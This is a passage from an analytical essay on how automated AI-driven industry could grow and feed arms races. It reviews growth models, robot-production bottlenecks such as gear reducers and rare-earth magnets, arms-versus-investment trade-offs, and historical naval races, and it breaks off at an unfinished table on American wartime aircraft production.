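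The model also implies that a planner who wants as much as possible of any product, including weapons, at a distant date should first build the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to that product near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem. A state that could be sure of peace for several years would therefore start by building factories it could later convert to arms production, while one that feared an attack next year would have to buy weapons immediately, even though each early purchase would slow its growth.

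### How much faster better methods could make it

Present factories suit an economy where labour is expensive and equipment lasts for decades. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that existing or older methods, chosen to suit cheap labour, could raise the von Neumann rate to between 1 and 2 a year, so that an economy that reinvested everything would double every four to eight months. Binder is most confident about the gain from leaving out what only human workers need, especially offices. Other gains come from cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and from methods that use more labour and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947 might need fifty workers where one from 2017 needs five, but it ties up less capital per tonne of steel, so it may be the better choice if robots do the work.

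Construction lags limit these gains. Suppose capital produces new capital at a rate a, and new capital takes τ years to start work. The capital that starts work today comes from output τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e<sup>−gτ</sup>, so growth satisfies

g = a × e<sup>−gτ</sup>

With a lag of six months, doubling a from 0.2 to 0.4 nearly doubles growth, from 0.18 to 0.34 a year. Doubling a from 2 to 4 raises growth only from 1.13 to 1.71. Some delays also have a physical minimum. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to reduce the number of faulty chips.

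New technology could shorten some of the delays or make equipment cheaper, but energy would still limit growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day. The panel needs ten days to produce as much energy as it took to build, which would cap the growth rate of an economy that relied on such panels, even if everything else were free.

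### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches a similar initial doubling time with simpler methods. It divides the explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things at the scale of atoms.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers wearing cameras and microphones would receive constant advice, which might double their productivity. Better-run firms might then triple output, and people moving from office jobs to manual work might double it again. If this is right, a country with many manual workers could greatly expand its arms production before it had many robots.

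But the tenfold figure seems too high for industries that depend on heavy equipment. A steelworker with perfect instructions can't pour more steel than the furnace holds. Binder's growth rates imply that running every plant every hour of the week would only about double output. Binder found a much smaller gain from better management, because the best tenth of manufacturing plants produce roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and AI could probably close only about a third of that gap. Tenfold growth would therefore require many more factories and power stations as well as better-directed workers.

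For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought used two methods to estimate how fast robots could double in number. One compares the annual output of US manufacturing with the value of its buildings and equipment. The buildings and equipment are worth about twice the annual output, so manufacturing would take about two years to reproduce them. Davidson and Hadshar reduced this to a year or less because AI could run the factories better.

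The other method compares a robot's earnings with its price. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer does work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price applies only if existing factories make the robots. Rapid growth would soon require new factories, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthened the estimate to one or two years, then shortened it to about a year because AI would replace the human designers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

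The note's main text gives a first doubling time on the order of a year, but an appendix gives a few years as more likely. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Growth would then accelerate if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them. Forethought estimates from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks. This limit is based on how fast animals multiply, since fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether steelworks and chip factories could.

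### What robot makers can produce

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the current robot industry. It assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion and mostly leaves out robots that build robots, so it describes the years before the growth in Binder's model begins.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
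|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Humanoid output has grown much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers have wanted the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms are the most established industrial product in the table and have grown the slowest.

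A sudden rise in demand would make robot production grow faster. Denain and Rivière looked at cases such as US aircraft production in the Second World War and artillery shell production after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the cases most like robots, the surge multiplied the annual growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. Drone output now grows by a factor of about 1.29 a year, so an increase at the low end of that range would raise the factor to about 1.8, which means output would double in about 14 months. Across the established types of robot, Denain and Rivière estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months. These are close to Binder's figures for a whole economy, although they apply to a few products that could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

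Building new factories would cause the first delay. This can take as little as six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries, where converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them. A large state could recruit these workers without serious difficulty.

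Precision gearing is a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so each main joint of a robot needs a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid uses six, which caps output at 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other product uses any. Cycloidal reducers, another type, give the same cap, since the world makes 2 million a year and each robot uses four. This cap is about 30 times the humanoid output of 2025. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

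Reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, so their makers can expand. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a surge in demand. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In Binder's transition model, the total number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder regards this path as broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's, but reaching 20 million by then would take annual output near the top of their plausible range, unless robots were already helping to build robots.

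The gearing problem also shows a weakness of input-output tables. A table with 398 industries groups reducers into a much larger category, which hides any shortage of them. Binder's model can therefore show that an economy has enough total machine-making capacity even when it lacks a part that every robot needs to move. Each such shortage would probably delay growth by a year or two, since other factories could learn to make most parts, but several shortages could occur one after another.

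### Objections from economists

Epoch AI's review *Explosive Growth from AI* found that standard growth models often predict explosive growth if AI can replace people at most or all tasks. Trammell and Korinek conclude from the theoretical literature that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if humans still did all the research. These findings answer part of the scepticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, which points out that rich countries already struggle to sustain growth of 3% a year. Those countries are held back by slow workforce growth and the difficulty of finding new ideas, and an economy that can build its own workers has neither problem at first.

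A common objection is that people will still have to do some of the work. Binder replies that if humans must do one task in twenty, displaced workers can move to that task, and output can grow twentyfold before workers run short. This works only if people can learn the remaining jobs quickly, which is doubtful if those jobs are highly skilled. The economist Pascual Restrepo goes further in *We Won't be Missed*, arguing that an economy with enough computing power would automate all the work that growth depends on, so any jobs left to people would not be essential to growth.

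*Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raises two further objections. One is the Baumol effect. As machines make goods cheaper, people spend more of their income on services that still need human workers. This could hold back growth in the total value of output, but it matters less for arms, because the number of shells a country can make does not depend on the price of services such as haircuts.

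The think tank's other objection is that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity began to enter industry in the 1890s and did not fully replace steam until the 1940s. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster, because they could fit into a business much as new employees do, and thinks a few years of delay are unimportant when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That may be reasonable for the eventual size of the world economy, but a few years of slow adoption could decide which of two competing states is stronger. By Binder's own arithmetic, a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

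Governments might also restrict automation. Epoch AI concludes that intense regulation could prevent a massive acceleration. Binder thinks a complete stop is unlikely because, even if the United States and China agreed to one, they would have to prevent every other country from obtaining the machines. But rivals could still slow one another by refusing to sell chips and machine tools.

In a version of *The Industrial Explosion* with readers' comments, Davidson and Hadshar guess that scarce materials won't be a bottleneck, because shortages have never capped economic growth. One reader disagreed, noting that for most of history a shortage of good land kept people close to subsistence. Binder's estimates for individual metals are more useful than either generalisation. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper mining would need about twice as much equipment per tonne in an economy five times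 today's size, and about 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size, though aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Since mining is only about 1% of output, even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little.

Readers of *AI Industrial Takeoff* also asked who would buy so much output. One suggested that the owners of the machines might have arms races with each other, since "there's no limit to how expensive or destructive an arms race can get". Another answered that this was a special scenario rather than a normal extension of present economics. The von Neumann rate measures only how fast an economy can grow if its owners want it to, so it can't show whether they would want that growth.

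Grilo (2026) wrote in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly concedes this, describing the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, which may be right. The estimates are therefore good evidence that a fully automated economy could double in one to three years, but they don't estimate how likely such an economy is.

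### What is different about weapons

The industries that expand fastest in Binder's model also make most of what goes into weapons: machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics. An economy built for growth could therefore switch to arms more easily than today's, which produces mostly services. Output of simple weapons has also grown quickly in recent years. Denain and Rivière found that US and European output of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, doubling about every 16 months. Human workers made those shells, but output started from a low level and governments were willing to pay for new production lines.

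Complicated weapons depend on parts that few firms make. According to a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod*, many of the bearings, chips and alloys in American missiles come from small family firms, and often only one firm makes a given part. China or Russia also controls some of the steps between the mine and the missile. AI-run machine shops could perhaps copy a bearing within weeks, but developing a new source of ore and building a refinery would take longer.

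Rare-earth magnets are a good example, because the motors in robots and drones use them, as do many guided weapons. The Hoover Institution's *Chokepoints and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* describes how they gave China great leverage in its trade dispute with the United States. The scarcest ingredient is dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures and comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Binder estimates that getting enough of it for a much larger economy would mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Ferrite magnets could replace rare-earth ones, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors would be heavier.

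This only adds to costs for the world economy, but a state whose rival controls the supply might have to stop production until new mines opened. Binder's calculation treats each economy as closed and does not account for who owns the deposits, so it probably overstates how fast a state could grow after a rival cut off its imports.

People disagree more about chips. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could plausibly be the main bottleneck for the whole economy. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that builders can allow for long delays by starting more factories. But Binder acknowledged that the tables might hide a chip shortage within a larger industry. An army of autonomous weapons would make the problem worse, because the weapons would compete with robots and data centres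 for the same chips. A new chip factory would still need months to bring its faults under control, even if more money were spent.

Explosives and rocket propellants are made mostly from ordinary chemicals, but plants must keep their buildings far apart so that one accident doesn't destroy everything, and large rocket motors need days to cure. Automation would remove the danger to workers, so governments might accept more accidents, but they would still not want to lose a whole plant. Explosives factories would therefore probably need more land than other factories and might be harder to expand quickly.

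New weapons also need testing. Engineers need an area clear of ships and aircraft to test a long-range missile, and they have to study each failure before they try again. Simulations could replace some trials, but a government is unlikely to rely on a weapon that has never flown. If a test programme takes two years and industry doubles every year, industry will be four times as large by the time the design is ready. States in a hurry might therefore build enormous numbers of weapons they have already tested, such as shells and simple drones, and introduce new designs more slowly than their industrial growth suggests.

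## Models of whether arms spending speeds or slows growth

Missiles can't be used to build factories, so an arms race could slow the industrial growth that supplies it. But rivalry can also lead a state to invest more than its citizens would choose in peacetime. The net effect depends on what the arms replace. Growth falls if they replace new factories, stays the same if they replace household consumption, and may rise if they come from factories that would otherwise stand idle.

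### How rivalry affects investment

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares two countries of equal size, each able to grow at 0.80 a year if it reinvests all its output. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first grows about fivefold in two years while the second slightly more than doubles. The first then produces about twice as much, so a government that lets its citizens consume freely could soon fall behind a rival that reinvests more.

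How much difference rivalry makes depends on how much people would save anyway. In the standard economic model of saving, the growth rate they would choose is

g = (r − ρ)/θ

Here r is the fastest growth possible, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is small, people reinvest about 1/θ of output. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2, so they would reinvest between half and nearly all of it. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average estimate was 1.35, which implies reinvesting 74%. Raising that to 100% would shorten the economy's doubling time from about 14 months to about 10. Even an economy that reinvested half would double every 20 months by Binder's estimate. Rivalry would therefore speed up an industrial explosion that was already fast.

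Fear of war has the opposite effect on private investors, because it makes them prefer to consume while they can. If they see about a 20% chance each year of losing everything, ρ rises by about 0.2, and with θ at 1 the growth they would choose falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A government that wanted faster growth in a dangerous period might have to force its citizens to save.

### Arms now or factories first

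Suppose that states A and B each start with 100 units of capital, which grows continuously at a rate of 0.7 a year if they reinvest all their output. A unit of arms takes as much output to make as a unit of capital, and neither wears out. For three years, A reinvests everything, while B spends half its output on arms and reinvests the rest. A then has 817 units of capital, while B has 286 units of capital and 186 units of arms.

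If both now make only arms, A produces 572 a year and B produces 200. A closes B's lead of 186 in 186/(572 − 200) = 0.5 years. Six months later, A has arms worth 572 and B has 386, and A's advantage continues to grow. A's choice is better if A can survive the three years in which B had weapons and A had none, and the six months A then needs to catch up.

The table extends the example to other arms shares, with each state holding its share constant.

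| Share of output spent on arms | Capital after 3 years | Arms after 3 years | Capital after 5 years | Arms after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 817 | 0 | 3,312 | 0 |
| 10% | 662 | 62 | 2,334 | 248 |
| 30% | 435 | 144 | 1,159 | 454 |
| 50% | 286 | 186 | 575 | 475 |
| 100% | 100 | 210 | 100 | 350 |

In the model, the state that spends everything on arms has the largest arsenal after three years. After five, it has fewer weapons than a state that spent only 30% on arms, and less than a tenth of that state's capital. In the eighth year, even a state that spends 10% overtakes it in arms. Very high arms spending therefore makes sense only for a state that expects to fight soon.

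A state that knew when war would come could do better than any constant share by building factories first and switching to arms near the end, as the turnpike theorem implies. In this example, the best time to switch is about 17 months (1/0.7 years) before the war. If war were three years away, the state would reach capital of 300 after 19 months and then produce arms worth 300. B ends the same three years with less capital and 38% fewer arms. But the state that builds first has fewer weapons than B for slightly more than two years, and B may attack during that time.

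A could reduce the danger with a small force. If it spent 10% of its output on arms, it would have a third of B's arms after three years, and its capital would be about a fifth smaller than if it had bought none. A third might be enough if one unit of defence could offset three of attack. But A would have less than a quarter of B's arms after the first year, so it would still be vulnerable early on. An existing, secure nuclear arsenal might protect it more cheaply.

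The result also depends on how quickly A can convert its factories and how quickly weapons become obsolete. A switches to arms instantly in the example, but Denain and Rivière found that converting a car plant takes six to ten months in most Western countries. If A needed six months to convert its factories and B needed none, A would take about 15 months to draw level, but B's oldest weapons might be obsolete by then. If arms lost 30% of their value each year because designs kept improving, B's arsenal after three years would be worth 132 instead of 186.

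An arms race between patient states might therefore look like an investment boom for years, and each state would find it hard to tell whether its rival was preparing for war or only growing its economy.

### Studies of military spending and growth

In the economies that researchers have studied, military spending has no clear long-run effect on growth. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) reviews this research for the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre. In the 1970s the economist Emile Benoit observed that the countries with the heaviest military burdens had grown fastest. Later studies found both positive and negative relationships. One review that pooled their results found a positive effect, and a later one with an updated sample found none.

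The end of the Cold War did not clearly help growth either. US military spending fell from about 8% of output in the 1960s to less than 4% before the recent rearmament, but annual growth also fell, from roughly 4% to below 3%. Many other things changed over the same decades, so this doesn't show that disarmament slowed growth, but it suggests that arms spending of a few per cent of output matters less than those other changes.

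To measure how military spending affects output, economists have studied US build-ups that followed events abroad and so had little to do with the state of the US economy. They estimate the multiplier, the rise in total output for each extra dollar the government spends. Valerie Ramey found a multiplier of about one. When Ramey and Sarah Zubairy included the two world wars, they got about two thirds, so private spending fell by about a dollar for every three dollars of military spending. Comparisons between US states give a multiplier of 1.5, but they leave out the higher interest rates and taxes that a national build-up can bring.

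From such estimates, Ilzetzki calculates that Europe's output would rise by 0.9% to 1.5% if its military spending went from 2% to 3.5% of output. This is a rise in the level of output, not in its yearly growth rate. It also depends on the economy having spare workers and machines, or people willing to work longer hours. An automated economy already growing as fast as it could would have no spare capacity, so building tanks would mean building fewer productive machines.

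The multiplier would matter again if people ran out of things to want, because orders for arms could then put idle factories to work, much as government spending can in a recession. The idle capacity would make arms cheaper for a government, but orders for solar panels or machine tools would use the same factories and leave the state with more productive capacity than arms would.

Military spending might also raise growth by improving technology. Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary increase worth 1% of output could raise long-run productivity by about a quarter of a per cent, through research and production experience. In US aircraft factories during the Second World War, productivity rose by 0.4% within a year of a 1% increase in orders. The gains were larger at plants already working near capacity, where managers had to find new methods. They adopted production lines from the car industry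 and contracted out more than 30% of working hours to suppliers.

Automated factories would probably gain less from making arms specifically. Making a million robots would improve production methods as much as making a million drones, and AI might find many improvements without large orders. One of the studies Ilzetzki reviews found that other public research brings higher returns than military research. Many military inventions were put to civilian use during the Cold War, but armed forces now often adopt civilian technology, such as drones and cybersecurity methods. If that continues, a state that wanted better weapons might do well to invest in its civilian industry first.

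### A model in which moderate arms spending raises growth

Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, combines the cost of arms and their possible benefit to technology in one equation. Output is proportional to capital, and people save a fraction s of whatever output the military leaves. If m is the arms share, the growth rate is

g = s(1 − m)A<sub>0</sub>(1 + φm − χm<sup>2</sup>) − δ

A<sub>0</sub> is the output per unit of capital without military spending, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. The factor (1 − m) accounts for the investment that arms displace. The constant φ measures how much military research helps productivity, and χ measures the harm from too much of that research, such as secrecy and the loss of scientists to weapons work.

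Chakraborty sets s at 0.2, A<sub>0</sub> at 0.3, δ at 0.05, φ at 5 and χ at 60. With these values, growth is 1.0% a year with no arms spending, peaks at about 1.4% when the arms share is 3.2%, and reaches zero when the share is just under 10%.

The peak follows from the choice of constants. Growth rises at first if φ is above 1 and falls from the start if it is below 1. With φ at 5, spending 1% of output on arms makes all the country's capital 4.4% more productive. Ilzetzki estimates a gain of only about a quarter of a per cent from a temporary increase of the same size, although permanent spending could achieve more over time. Chakraborty acknowledges choosing φ and χ to produce a plausible hump rather than estimating them from data. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for moderate arms spending to raise growth, but it is not evidence that such spending does so.

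It also includes a war between a rich country based on the United States and a poorer one based on Iran. The richer country's arms share doubles to 7%, and its growth falls from 3.5% to 2.4%. The poorer country's share rises from 3% to 10%, and its economy goes from shrinking by 1.4% a year to shrinking by 6.2%. Part of this difference comes from an assumption that war destroys capital three times as fast in the poorer country.

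The simpler version without φ and χ is probably a better guide for an automated economy. If the economy could grow at 0.7 a year without arms spending, a modest arms share of 3% would slow growth only slightly, to 0.679, and lengthen the doubling time by about 11 days. After five years, capital would be 10% smaller than it would have been. An arms share of 50% would double the doubling time.

### Whether an early lead keeps growing

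If two economies both double every year, the ratio between them never changes, so a state that starts two years late still has a quarter of its rival's output ten years later. The rival can increase its relative lead only by investing a larger share of its output or by growing faster for some other reason.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, suggests such a reason. Once output can buy more AI and robot workers, a larger economy can also do more research and gain more experience, so its growth rate may rise with its size. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

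Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

where Y<sub>0</sub> is an economy's initial output and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the other has 40% and grows at 4%. The larger country has 69% of world output after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 98% after sixteen and a half. The equation can't hold for ever, since it makes the larger country's output infinite soon afterwards, but it shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming without any war.

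Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow a bloc of the countries that produce the other 75%. Davidson concludes that the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar change could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

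No country makes everything it needs, however, so a leader that stopped trading would have to recreate steps of the chip supply chain that other countries now perform. Davidson imagines every country's output falling by two thirds for a while. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its relative position, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover the loss in less than two years. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But a rival could attack during this period of weakness, so the leader would probably want to be well armed before withdrawing.

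The objection Davidson finds most persuasive is that rivals could copy the technology. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. A rival could take apart any robot or chip it managed to buy. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German workers, for example, might use American AI to learn how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there.

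A government could prevent this only by blocking many profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer. Davidson thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop copying, but doubts that the United States would do so alone. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian states, since that effort has already begun with export controls on AI chips. China could lead a similar bloc.

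A bloc of 51 out of 100 equal members might hesitate to outgrow the other 49 for fear that 26 of the 51 would later do the same to the other 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

A state could make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy while it was ahead. It would then keep its advantage even after others had copied all its technology. It is unclear whether a state with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of that energy, since other states would have strong reason to resist.

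Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of the analysis, but a country that saw its share of world output falling towards 2% probably wouldn't accept this peacefully. It could arm heavily before it fell too far behind, and the leader would then need forces to protect its factories. Even if the leader tried to outgrow the world peacefully, there would therefore still be demand for arms, unless it could offer guarantees that its rivals believed.

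### Decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when a lead in AI would last. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps widening by itself, so that the country behind can no longer restore the balance by changing its policies. Whether the leader could turn this economic lead into military dominance is a separate question.

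The simplest version of the model follows two gaps between a leader and a follower. The gap in the quality of their AI is x, and the gap in how widely they use it is z. After any initial head start has faded, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = λ<sub>x</sub>x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ<sub>z</sub>z

The two λs are negative if each gap tends to close by itself, for example through copying. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ (no longer the discount rate) measures how much improving the AI widens its use. Even if both λs are negative, the gaps grow whenever βρ is larger than λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>.

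For example, suppose both λs are −0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, copying is the stronger effect and the gaps shrink by about 10% a year in the long run. If β and ρ are 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10% a year, even though each would close without the other. A shortage of computing hardware can slow this process by limiting how much AI each side can use, but it can also protect the leader, whose higher income pays for more chips and data centres.

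Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen constants. In about a fifth of them, the follower's economy converged with the leader's. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. With a gap that large, a leader that invested 10% of its output in hardware would be investing ten times the follower's entire output every year.

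These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The simulations drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a lead in AI quality reinforced itself in more than 60% of them. It did so in 96% of those that ended with a hundredfold gap. The other ranges also favour divergence. The product βρ averages 0.25, while λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> can't exceed 0.108 when both λs are negative. Sytsma chose wide ranges for β and ρ for lack of data to estimate them. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what would make a lead last than for judging how likely a lead is to last.

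Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One set of policies restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needed to expand. At medium strength, these policies prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases where AI quality did not reinforce itself, but in only 6% of cases where it did. Earlier action generally worked better, which gives a follower a reason to act, possibly by attacking first, before it knows how large the leader's advantage will become.

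The model does not include military spending. Adding it would probably reduce the income available for hardware and so weaken one of the ways a lead sustains itself. A follower might even gain from an arms race that forced the leader to build weapons instead of data centres, if the race cost the follower less. That is doubtful when the leader is much richer, because the same quantity of arms takes a larger share of the follower's output.

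### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. They also suggest that producing twice as much as a rival might bring a 30-year technological lead, which could be enough for military dominance.

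An authoritarian government's most plausible advantage is that it can hold down consumption and override objections to new factories. Suppose a democracy automates first and reinvests half its output, while an authoritarian state automates two years later and reinvests 80%. If each would grow at a rate of 0.7 a year by reinvesting everything, the democracy grows at 0.35 and the authoritarian state at 0.56. Starting from equal size, the authoritarian state catches up about three years and four months after it automates. A lasting difference in saving could therefore outweigh a two-year lead in AI.

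Any advantage authoritarian states have in building faster might not last. Democracies have cut consumption sharply in emergencies, and the United States banned the sale of new cars during the Second World War. In Binder's transition model, investing more than about 70% of output adds nothing in the first years. Authoritarian rulers also might not invest what they took from households, since they could spend it on their own security or on favoured firms. The economist Michelle Garfinkel has argued that democracy helps countries avoid wasteful arms races. If so, a democracy might spend a smaller share of its output on arms and have more left to invest. It is therefore plausible that particular authoritarian states would build faster, but there is little evidence that authoritarian states generally would.

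### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a race in which the United States and China each build both robots and weapons. Each government's fear of the other helps to justify the speed of the buildup. Both governments create special economic zones where AI can direct construction without the usual regulations. An American AI company buys and converts car factories, and robot production is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028.

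The scenario is a story about what might happen, so it isn't evidence that rivalry would produce such growth. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly make in a year by the end of 2030. The figures are not directly comparable because the scenario counts other kinds of robot and assumes superhuman AI designs both the machines and the factories. It also assumes governments let the AI build almost without restriction, which is the political choice that most needs explaining.

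A revised version of the scenario's forecasting model, published in December 2025, put the full automation of computer programming about three years later than the original model had. A later start would give governments more time to agree on limits, but it would not by itself slow the robot economy's growth once it began.

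## Historical arms races and where they stopped

Governments in past arms races have stopped buying a weapon because they ran short of money, workers or targets, or because they agreed to stop. Automated industry would remove only some of these limits. Good production figures survive for the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, for American industry in the Second World War, and for the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. These three cases can show whether demand for arms has ever met a limit that more factories would not have lifted, though finding out how often races end in a particular way would take samples of many races.

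### The race for dreadnoughts

A German law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. According to Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. That ratio would give Germany a fighting chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz expected it to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

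In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own large stock. Germany planned three large ships a year under a law of 1906, then four a year under a law of 1908. Britain approved two for 1908–1909 and eight for the following year. It had started building all eight by May 1910, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

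In April 1909, no pair of fleets could have satisfied both Britain and Germany. Britain would have accepted a 60% lead, but Tirpitz would concede only four British ships to every three German ones. If Germany had 15 ships, Britain would want 24, Germany would then want 18, and Britain would want almost 29, with both fleets growing by a fifth in each round. In Richardson's model, this race never settles because the product of the two reactions (1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2) is greater than one.

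The naval race between Britain and Germany slowed because Germany could not afford to keep up. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, 73% more than Germany's 26. The historian A. J. P. Taylor compiled the two governments' planned annual spending, in millions of pounds.

| | 1900 | 1910 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British navy | 29.2 | 40.4 | 47.4 |
| German navy | 7.4 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
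| German army | 33.6 | 40.8 | 88.4 |

Taylor put all arms spending in 1914 at 3.4% of national income in Britain and 4.6% in Germany, so the navies alone took about 2% in Britain and 1% in Germany. The race enlarged the shipyards and the firms that made guns and armour. Bönker notes that these firms and their supporters in politics and the press then made it harder to cut spending. But orders worth 1% or 2% of national income were too small to drive growth in either economy.

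Germany ran short of money for ships even though its national income, on Taylor's figures, was slightly larger than Britain's. The German states kept most income taxes, and in 1909 conservatives in the national parliament defeated a tax on inheritances. In the same year the British government proposed higher taxes on large incomes, estates and land, which set off a constitutional crisis but eventually passed. Political resistance to taxes, rather than industrial capacity, therefore limited the German fleet.

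They agreed to more when the army needed it. Critics inside and outside the German government had argued that land power should come first again, and Russia's army was growing. A one-off levy on wealth in 1913 helped pay for a much larger German army. Between 1910 and 1914 the navy's budget rose by less than a tenth while the army's more than doubled, and the total rose by 80%. Germany still wanted more arms after the navy's rapid growth ended, but its demand had shifted to the army and to another rival.

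Negotiation had little to do with how the Anglo-German naval race ended. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin for talks in February 1912, but Bönker thinks they could not have succeeded. Neither government would accept a disadvantage, and Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, could block any compromise.

### A ceiling on battleships

The next naval race ended in an agreement. By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new battleships, and the navy took nearly a third of the Japanese government's budget. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of their capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped many ships and agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new capital ships for ten years.

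The treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit their number. Navies soon began building cruisers up to the permitted size. A conference in Geneva failed to limit their number in 1927. A treaty signed in London in 1930 set limits for the three largest navies, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

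A treaty between automated economies might have the same weakness. If it limited drones and missiles but not factories, robots and power stations, states could compete instead by building capacity that could be converted to military production.

Battleships were also unusually easy to limit. Each took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch, so rivals would have had plenty of warning if a government cheated. All the governments wanted to save money as well. Automation would make limits harder to agree on and enforce, because a factory could turn out small drones in weeks, inspectors would struggle to count them, and a government would save little by leaving its machines idle.

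### American production in the Second World War

The United States later came much closer to the contest model's predicted arms share of one half. Defence spending rose from 1.6% of output in 1940 to 37.2% in 1945, according to the historian Christopher Tassava. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) gives 37.5% for the same peak. The aircraft figures below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

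| Year | Military aircraft | Total airframe weight (million pounds) | Defence spending as a share of output |
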